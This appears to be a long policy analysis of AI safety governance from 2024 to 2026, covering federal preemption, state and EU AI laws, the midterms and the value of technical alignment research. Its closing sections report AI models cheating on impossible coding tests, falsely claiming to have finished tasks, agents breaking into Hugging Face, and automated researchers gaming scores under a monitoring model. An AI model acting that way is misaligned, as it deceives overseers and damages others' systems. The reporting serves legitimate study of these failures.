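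A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, and Trump then acted without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose rules were judged too burdensome would also lose access to part of the federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and conditions on funding.

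These tools may have worked in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. He had disliked parts of the original since he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hurried him. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflicted.

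The laws on catastrophic risk did better. New York finished its amendments and Illinois passed SB 315 after the order, and California has not repealed SB 53. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president were unwilling to act, the Daily Herald reported.

The fight returned to Congress in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wants to make the federal testing centre permanent, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the same subjects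 that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover.

After the midterms Trahan changed direction, and on 19 November she released an outline for floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive and only weaker ones would be overridden. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan might go ahead without him. Three days after the outline, the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children while Washington handled national risks (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). This should only partly reassure the AI safety field, because the governors were willing to leave catastrophic risk to Washington.

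At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a statute on preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill similar to California's earlier in the year and plans to bring it back. He objected to the three-year version of preemption, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," as quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

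People in the field tend to give the case for preemption too little attention. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that one state's rules on model development can become national regulation in practice. Cato is right about the reach of these laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the laws apply to effectively any major developer in the world. California's rules may shape the models that Texans use, even though Texans can't vote for California's legislators.

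The complaint about conflicting rules is weaker here. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and much of the same text, and a developer can satisfy all three by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA gave age verification as his example of conflicting state laws, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Publishing safety frameworks seems unlikely to account for much of it.

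### European rules

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before the governance bet, and the EU added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it would cover a model the size of GPT-4, which the state laws would not.

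The Commission could not fine anybody under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, the EU AI Act is by far the strongest law to have survived, and an American president cannot revoke it. But models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's investigations under its other technology laws have often taken more than a year, so a fine within the first few months would have been surprising.

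The field can claim only a little credit for the AI Act itself. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to include general-purpose models, but ChatGPT's release during the negotiations made those models difficult to leave out. The field had a clearer influence on the code of practice, which tells developers how to meet the Act's duties. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote it, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of another. Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

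### Who can claim the state laws

SB 53 is the strongest evidence in the field's favor. Two of the three sponsors listed by the Assembly committee, Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, work on AI safety. The third, Economic Security California Action, focuses mostly on economic power. Unions, other civil society groups and Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

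The wording of SB 53 is even better evidence of the AI safety field's influence. When Cantwell defended state laws in the Senate, she talked about robocalls and deepfakes, but SB 53 covers the field's own concerns: biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that escape control. Legislators would surely have regulated AI without the field, but they probably wouldn't have chosen these subjects.

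Still, Wiener wrote the bill, Newsom's advisers shaped it and Newsom decided how strong it could be. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary in June, while Wiener won a seat in November, according to NDTV Profit. Illinois copied much of its law from California, so the field's share of the credit there comes partly from its earlier work. This supports the bet in a way that staff and grant counts don't capture, because a small group that gets one state to adopt a text may not have to start again in the next.

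### What companies did differently

AI laws are better judged by what they made companies do that they would not otherwise have done than by how many passed. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on all sorts of subjects. Even counting only the California, New York and Illinois laws is misleading, because all three cover roughly the same few companies and only California's SB 53 had its main duties in force in 2026. New York will mainly add faster reporting and a regulator in 2027, and Illinois will add audits in 2028.

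SB 53 has probably mattered little so far for the leading companies. The legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework shortly before the law took effect, but it had been publishing its policies since 2023. The law should matter more for companies that published less or ignored what they had published. Chan thought xAI had plausibly broken its own policy, and a breach of that kind in California can now cost up to $1 million.

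Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause was an early test of SB 53, which had been in force for eight weeks and did not prevent the change. The law lets a developer weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may even encourage vague commitments, since a company that promises less is less likely to break its promises. Competition seems enough to explain Anthropic's change, but other companies' lawyers have probably noticed the incentive.

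The state laws also were not the reason companies held back models in 2026. SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release, and Anthropic and OpenAI made those decisions themselves.

No company seems to have been penalized under SB 53 yet. Companies may be complying, the attorney general may not be looking very hard, or the duties may be so easy to meet that a company would breach them only by accident. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Californian whistleblowers can bring their own retaliation suits, so this part of the law does not depend on the attorney general choosing to enforce it.

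Better evidence will come slowly. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the safety incidents developers disclose to it. The office will combine and anonymise these disclosures, so the public may learn that something went wrong but not which company was responsible or whether it changed anything afterwards.

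## Public opinion and the 2026 midterm elections

State laws last only as long as legislators want to keep them, and legislators pay attention to voters. If Brad Carson, who co-founded the campaign group Public First, is right that his side has already won over the public, and if the AI safety field's warnings are the reason, then the bet on governance produced public support that a new president cannot revoke. By the midterms, most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. But few ranked AI among their top concerns, and many of their objections to it had little to do with catastrophe.

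### Concern and priority

For years, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited. The figure was 52 per cent in August 2023 and 50 per cent in June 2025.

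Concern jumped within eight months and then stayed flat for about two years, while the field added many of its governance staff. People hired in 2024 cannot have caused a rise that was over by August 2023, though they may have helped keep concern from falling. The field is more likely to have contributed to the jump, because those eight months included the open letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement signed by leading scientists and company heads. But GPT-4 was also released in those months and ChatGPT spread to millions of users, so timing alone cannot separate the effects of the warnings from those of the products.

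Fear of catastrophe was also widespread early on. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A month later, 61 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity. Most of that difference probably comes from the wording, since someone can think AI endangers humanity through propaganda or war without expecting everyone to die.

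AI became a higher priority for Americans in 2026. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, a report for the progressive polling group Navigator Research, Boudreau (2026) found in September that 16 per cent of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December 2025. Over the same nine months, opinions of AI became much less favourable and opposition to local data centres grew.

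KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress. About 8 in 10 said the same of the cost of living, and 7 in 10 of ending the war with Iran. Investigating the Trump administration was about as popular a priority as AI laws.

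Support for regulation itself is broad. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 per cent wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December, and only 12 per cent wanted less. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. This is encouraging for organisations such as METR, although few of these respondents are likely to have had a particular evaluator in mind.

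### What drove the vote

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to an AP report in The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They took 56 per cent of the House vote to the Republicans' 42. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) notes that no party had won by that much since just after Watergate. AP attributes the win to voters who were angry about high prices and the Iran war, worried about corruption and unhappy with Trump.

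The polls seem to conflict on how much AI influenced votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in the NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. But after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan of Cygnal found that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1 per cent. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes him from a *Newsweek* webinar.

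Both results can be true. Voters can call prices, the war and data centres all major factors when they rate each issue separately, but they will usually pick prices if they have to name the main reason. The exit poll question also seems to have combined two subjects. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes it as asking about "AI and data centers", so people worried only about electricity bills and people worried only about extinction could have given the same answer.

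| Date | Poll | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Pew | US adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% |
| August 2023 | Pew | 11,201 US adults | The same | 52% |
| June 2025 | Pew | 5,023 US adults | The same | 50% |
| December 2025 | Navigator Research | Americans | Want more regulation of AI | 60% |
| October 2026 | Navigator Research | Americans | The same | 66% |
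| September 2026 | Boudreau, for Navigator | Americans | Name AI as a policy priority | 16% |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC | Registered voters | Want new AI laws to be a high priority | about 40% |
| November 2026 | NBC exit poll | Voters | AI and data centres a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| November 2026 | Cygnal | People polled after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |

Buchanan's figure implies that AI, as voters' main reason, could have shifted the national margin by roughly two points at most. Each 1 per cent of voters who switch parties changes the margin by two points, so even if all of his 1 per cent had switched from the Republicans to the Democrats because of AI, the Democrats would still have won by 12 points without those switches. AI could have had a larger effect as a secondary reason, by adding to a general sense that the government sided with rich companies.

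The data centre issue may have mattered more in particular states. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown built his Senate campaign around data centres and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, the "face of data centers". The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that the issue was hurting Husted. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promoted the state as the future centre of AI development. He then announced that it would stop issuing data centre permits, but still lost to Gina Hinojosa. But Democrats also won a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. A swing big enough to do that would probably have elected Brown whatever he said about data centres.

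### The local votes on data centres

Voters also decided dozens of local measures on data centres, and nearly all went against the industry. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) puts the total at nearly 40 measures, most outlets at 41, and Engadget at 45. NDTV Profit says that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

Voters sided against data centre developers on 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to the best-supported count, from the election reference site Ballotpedia. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same total with every measure counted. Voters approved 27 proposals to restrict or oppose data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large projects.

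The lower tallies came from unfinished counts. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), for example, reported at least 33 wins out of 41. Engadget's 45 came from a tracker on the morning after the election, when 33 measures had passed, six more looked likely to pass, one had failed and five places had not reported. The tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes advisory questions, zoning referendums and agreements with developers as well as bans. A broader definition would explain the four extra measures, and perhaps NDTV Profit's 43 cities too.

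WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports wide margins, with 79 per cent voting for a ban on large facilities in Sunbury and 87 per cent for restrictions in Perry. These places were not a random sample, because people mostly call a vote where a project is likely and opponents have already organised. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B. But opposition was also high nationally, with 76 per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll saying they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

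WVXU's reporter heard complaints mainly about electricity bills, but also about noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy about projects. The remedies address those complaints and don't require anyone to test an AI model. The most common limit in the Midwest was a cap on a site's power demand, typically 25 megawatts, and some measures impose only a pause, for example of 180 days. Ohio projects that already have permits will largely go ahead. The National Law Review expects existing data centres to become more valuable because new competitors will find it harder to build.

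Attitudes to data centres are still linked to attitudes to AI more generally. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, thought that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where nobody works. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Some people probably voted against data centres to express a view about AI models, which are much harder to vote against.

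### Campaign money and win rates

Two political networks fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, which wanted light federal rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Public First wanted stricter regulation and drew its money from Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won.

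These win rates, 59 per cent and 85 per cent, are weak evidence of which side had more influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing favourites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main group. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, which gave it an overall win rate of 91 per cent (84 of 92).

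Leading the Future followed a similar strategy. Many of its candidates had safe seats and little record on AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a late October analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future lost most of its bigger gambles, including the South Carolina Senate race, where two linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham.

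Backing candidates who are sure to win can still be a sensible use of money. A member of Congress who received help may take a group's calls, and a group that wants to stop legislation needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass it. But those allies may be unreliable. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed.

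Public First's record needs the same caution. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch, reports that several Republicans Public First supported lost and that it did better with Democrats, as one would expect in a year when Democrats won by 14 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely withdrew from supporting candidates directly in general elections. Public First's money more likely mattered in primaries such as Valerie Foushee's in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million and she narrowly won. But her challenger was a progressive, and the race was hardly a vote on AI safety.

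The winners also had different priorities. Public First could celebrate the election of both Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, but Rutinel helped design Colorado's AI law, which mainly addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher in June. Bores and Wiener had announced their campaigns in the same week of 2025, and Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025) called them both "AI safety champions". The Intercept found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's race, 42 per cent of their primary spending. NDTV Profit reported a slightly higher total, with $15 million from Public First supporting him and $8 million from Leading the Future opposing him.

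Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind California's SB 53, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI. Both men had reason to see it that way, and a higher profile is a poor substitute for a seat in Congress. Bores lost even though his side had almost twice as much money and he was running in a Democratic primary, where support for regulation should have been an advantage.

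Leading the Future did lose some support because of its victory. After protests from OpenAI's staff, Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it in October. The industry group's conduct prompted these reactions, and it is hard to see how the AI safety field could have planned for them.

### Did the warnings prepare the ground?

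People who credit the field can point out that its ideas had reached ordinary campaigning by 2026. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mocked technology bosses who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that after the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents, members of both parties proposed laws out of concern that developers were losing control of their models. Researchers in the field had spent years explaining what losing control would mean, and without that work Congress might have treated the break-in at Hugging Face as an ordinary hacking case.

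The other reading is that voters came to worry about AI for their own reasons. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from young union members in Michigan who worried that AI would destroy the careers they were starting. He thought voters were angry more about losing control over their lives than about any one thing AI had done. Child safety was another concern. Ben McAdams, a Democrat who won in Utah, said AI could cure cancer but also "destroy our kids". People would have had these worries, and the electricity bills, even if no AI safety organisation had existed.

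Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September offers a rough test of whether warnings about catastrophic risk turned voters against AI. His post and the calls for slower development around it, including the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, put that risk in the news shortly before the election. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) shows that opinion of AI improved during September. In the September survey, 42 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably, compared with 46 and 45 per cent in the first days of October.

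This test has weaknesses. Navigator published the September results nine days after Coxon's post, so some respondents may already have heard of it. Someone can also like using a chatbot and still think its successors might be deadly. But any effect the resignation had on opinions of AI was too small to outweigh whatever else people heard that month. The slower rise in AI's importance, between December and September, fits better with the spread of data centres and the summer's incidents.

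Public First's money doesn't fit the original governance bet either. The 2024 plan relied on officials and companies, whereas Public First tried to influence elections, after the political reversal had shown how easily officials could be replaced. Much of its money came from Anthropic and its founders, in whom the field had invested heavily. So Public First could count as a late result of the plan's effort to put people inside a company, but not of its effort to put them in government.

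The second reading seems closer to the truth. Without the field's governance work, Democrats would still have won Congress and Ohio towns would still have voted against data centres. Most voters would probably still have told NBC, as two-thirds did, that AI will harm society more than it helps. But Wiener would have had no law on catastrophic risk to campaign on, and legislators alarmed by the summer's attacks would have had fewer ready-made proposals. The field seems to have caused very little of voters' discontent but to have supplied some of the ideas for responding to it.

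### The risk of a party label

AI regulation is still not a partisan issue among the public. In Navigator's October poll, 74 per cent of Democrats, 61 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of independents wanted more regulation. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes on data centres. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre near them, even though they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

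Politicians are moving apart faster than voters. Dozens of Democrats won on platforms hostile to the technology industry, and Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. Republicans who turned against data centres late, such as Abbott and the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, still lost. Their colleagues may conclude that the shift came too late, or that it wasn't worth making.

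Democrats will have 56 votes in a Senate where most laws need 60, so a law on catastrophic risk will need at least four Republican senators even if every Democrat supports it. Trump can also veto it. Public First backed both Republicans and Democrats, and one of the Republicans who won, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. But several of the other Republicans it backed lost, so the new Congress will have fewer Republicans with any tie to the side that wants stricter rules.

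## What the same effort could have achieved in technical research

Whether the laws and institutes that the governance bet left behind were worth the effort depends on what the same people and money would have achieved in technical research. Only some policy analysts could have been alignment researchers, though critics sometimes write as if all of them could. The technical field would have struggled to supervise those who could, and AI systems can now do some of the work they would have done.

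### Who could have moved

At the end of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for the training programme MATS. For governance jobs, the main shortage was of candidates who knew how government works, such as which agencies exist and how a rule gets made. People learn this mostly by working in government. Technical employers wanted people who could find their way around a large codebase and had "research taste", a good sense of which ideas are worth testing. The two sets of skills have little in common, though the governance findings are less certain because Teichman did fewer interviews about those jobs.

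There are also practical barriers to moving people from policy work to technical research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's published work on hiring, notes that American policy staff usually have to live in or near Washington, and that some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. Someone who meets those conditions has often spent years preparing for policy work and would start technical research as a beginner.

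The review also reports high demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. These are the people technical research actually lost to governance, including Chan, who left alignment research.

McAleese's lists contain 195 governance staff at organisations founded after 2022. If a third of them could have done useful technical work instead, technical research would have gained 65 people, about a tenth of its 2025 size. That share is a guess, and probably a high one, since 50 of the 195 work at the European AI Office.

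Money should have been easier to move than people, who would have needed retraining, but someone still has to choose the projects. Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring senior people to run its technical grants, and according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. If Open Philanthropy had cut its governance grants, its technical grantmakers would have had more money to give away but no more time to find good projects.

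### Room for more researchers

Teichman's main finding is that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision and turn away promising beginners.

Admission rates fit this account. The table includes two UK AISI grant programmes, announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and *Strengthening AI resilience*.

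| Programme | What it offers | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | Research training with a mentor | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | The same | 4.3% |
| Many AI safety fellowships, 2026 | Research training | under 3% |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project, first round | Grants of up to £1 million | at most 7.5% (60 of more than 800) |
| UK AISI's Systemic Safety Grants | Grants of up to £200,000 | under 7% (20 of more than 300) |

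The rates exaggerate how hard it is to enter the field, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3 per cent chance at each of ten fellowships would have a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one. The fellowship figure also comes from unpublished research by the review's author. But the review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, three to four times the number McAleese counted in the whole technical field in 2025. A few dozen beginners from policy would have added to the competition for research jobs.

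People disagree about whether the growth in training has gone well. MATS staff say that participants' technical ability has risen steadily. A critic who hires for Lightcone thinks the typical participant has got worse, and complained that half of them couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme. Both could be right, since mentors increasingly choose people for their skill at running experiments. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026, so plenty of people are willing to mentor, but good mentors are scarce.

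The seniority of the people who moved therefore mattered more than their number. A recent graduate who chose a Washington fellowship over a technical one mostly freed a place for someone else. When an experienced researcher moved into policy in 2023, technical research lost their work and the supervision they would have given several junior researchers a year. Few such people moved, but they probably account for most of the loss.

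Compute doesn't seem to have been the main limit, at least by 2026. MATS (2026) offered technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for compute, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the research budget of Anthropic's fellows at about $15,000 a month. Access to the best models is harder to get. One reader of Chan's posts argued that most of the interesting or worrying behaviours do not appear in small models. The same reader argued that companies publish late or not at all, so an outsider may spend months on something a company already knows. Even Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

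Governments have helped with this. On its page for *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits and says it has over 100 technical staff. For a researcher who did not want to work at an AI company, a job at a government institute may have been the best way to study the most capable systems.

### The technical record

Chan thinks that the ambitious agendas in technical research have largely not succeeded since 2024, while ordinary trial-and-error methods have worked for longer than some people expected.

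He names four ambitious agendas:

- Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to break a network down into understandable parts.
- The Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic arguments, which looks for something like a proof of why a network behaves as it does.
- Singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks change as they learn.
- "Non-agentic AI scientists", systems that would answer scientific questions without pursuing goals of their own.

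Chan seems right if paying off means producing a method that could show a powerful model to be safe. But interpretability has had smaller uses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to make models resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. The agents' methods combined ordinary safety training with a 2024 interpretability finding that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activity. To reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, the agents adjusted a model's internal activity while it wrote its own training examples, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Interpretability has thus supplied useful tools but not the understanding its proponents hoped for. It is too early to say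 whether non-agentic AI scientists will succeed. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received a UK AISI alignment grant to build one.

The more optimistic half of Chan's view is in the third post of *Have we already lost?*. In April 2026 he thought that models were still bad at acting covertly, that their written reasoning was honest enough for monitors to use, and that larger models had not developed coherent long-term goals or tried to sabotage the companies building them.

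Some later figures support him. Chen and colleagues compared the released version of Claude Opus 4.8 with an early version that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. They tested both for ten kinds of misbehaviour using Petri, a tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations and scores its behaviour. The released model's score was 72 per cent of the way from the early version's score to a perfect one. That is a large but incomplete improvement from fairly ordinary methods.

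*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from UK AISI (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), collects worse figures from the companies' own reports. Given coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29 per cent of samples. In July, three months after Chan's post, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's explanation, that the agents were trying to understand the scoring, does not imply that they were saboteurs with long-term goals. But Chan's optimism now seems better founded for conversations than for long tasks that models carry out on their own.

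More researchers in 2023 might not have prevented this. Models could not yet work on their own for days, and many of the worrying behaviours appear only when they do.

### When AI does the experiments

In 2026 AI systems began to do some routine alignment research. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak with little human help.

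Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a harder test. A small, weak model taught a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The score was 0 if the larger model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems the agents had not worked on, but only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The trial tested only one idea and used simple scoring, but it is a reason to discount the results on small models.

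The August study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The automated researchers, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel and shared their results on a forum.
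3. Each wrote up a proposed method before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The researcher trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
5. They repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the remaining gap that a method closes:

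(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three-quarters of its gap to a score of 1. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score to a method that improves one benchmark but neglects another. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on a second would give 50 per cent with an ordinary average but only 30 per cent with a geometric mean. A method also had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact.

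The automated researchers made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. Their best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the researchers had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study gave 28 people, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of training models, and the study paid its human researchers $150.

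Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The automated result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes it look better than it is. The headline numbers can also mislead. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20 per cent on average. But Anthropic says Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which puts that proposal above 60 per cent. So at least one of the six had a very good idea without running any experiments.

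Chen and colleagues also found that agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. This suggests that an extra researcher whose job is to try variations on known methods would add less value. Teichman's interviewees likewise expect less demand for juniors who carry out experiments and more for people who can invent a new line of research.

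An extra researcher in 2023 might still have been useful in 2026, because the automated researchers relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on a technique published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the automated researchers closed 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29, although each version was run only once. They also needed several good benchmarks for each failure, and the improvements from optimising for a single one did not carry over. The people who built benchmarks between 2022 and 2025 were therefore especially useful, and many of the evaluators whom the 2024 plan encouraged were doing closely related work.

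### Judgement that AI cannot yet supply

People already knew how to measure the failures in the August study. Alignment research also includes questions with no agreed answer, such as whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in situations nobody can safely test. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", because they have no clear standard for a good answer and human judgement of them is systematically unreliable.

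They argue that automated research could lead a company to release a dangerous model in good faith, even if the AI doing the research is not plotting anything. Training rewards an AI for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be those reviewers miss. Shared mistakes also make combined results less reliable. Suppose five studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03 per cent. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, it is 20 per cent. Copies of one AI system are likely to share assumptions.

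The cheating in Anthropic's experiments is a milder form of the problem. Of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues checked, 39 involved cheating, mostly resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. The agents often described the cheating in their written reasoning, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic admits that cheating by future models may not be easy to catch.

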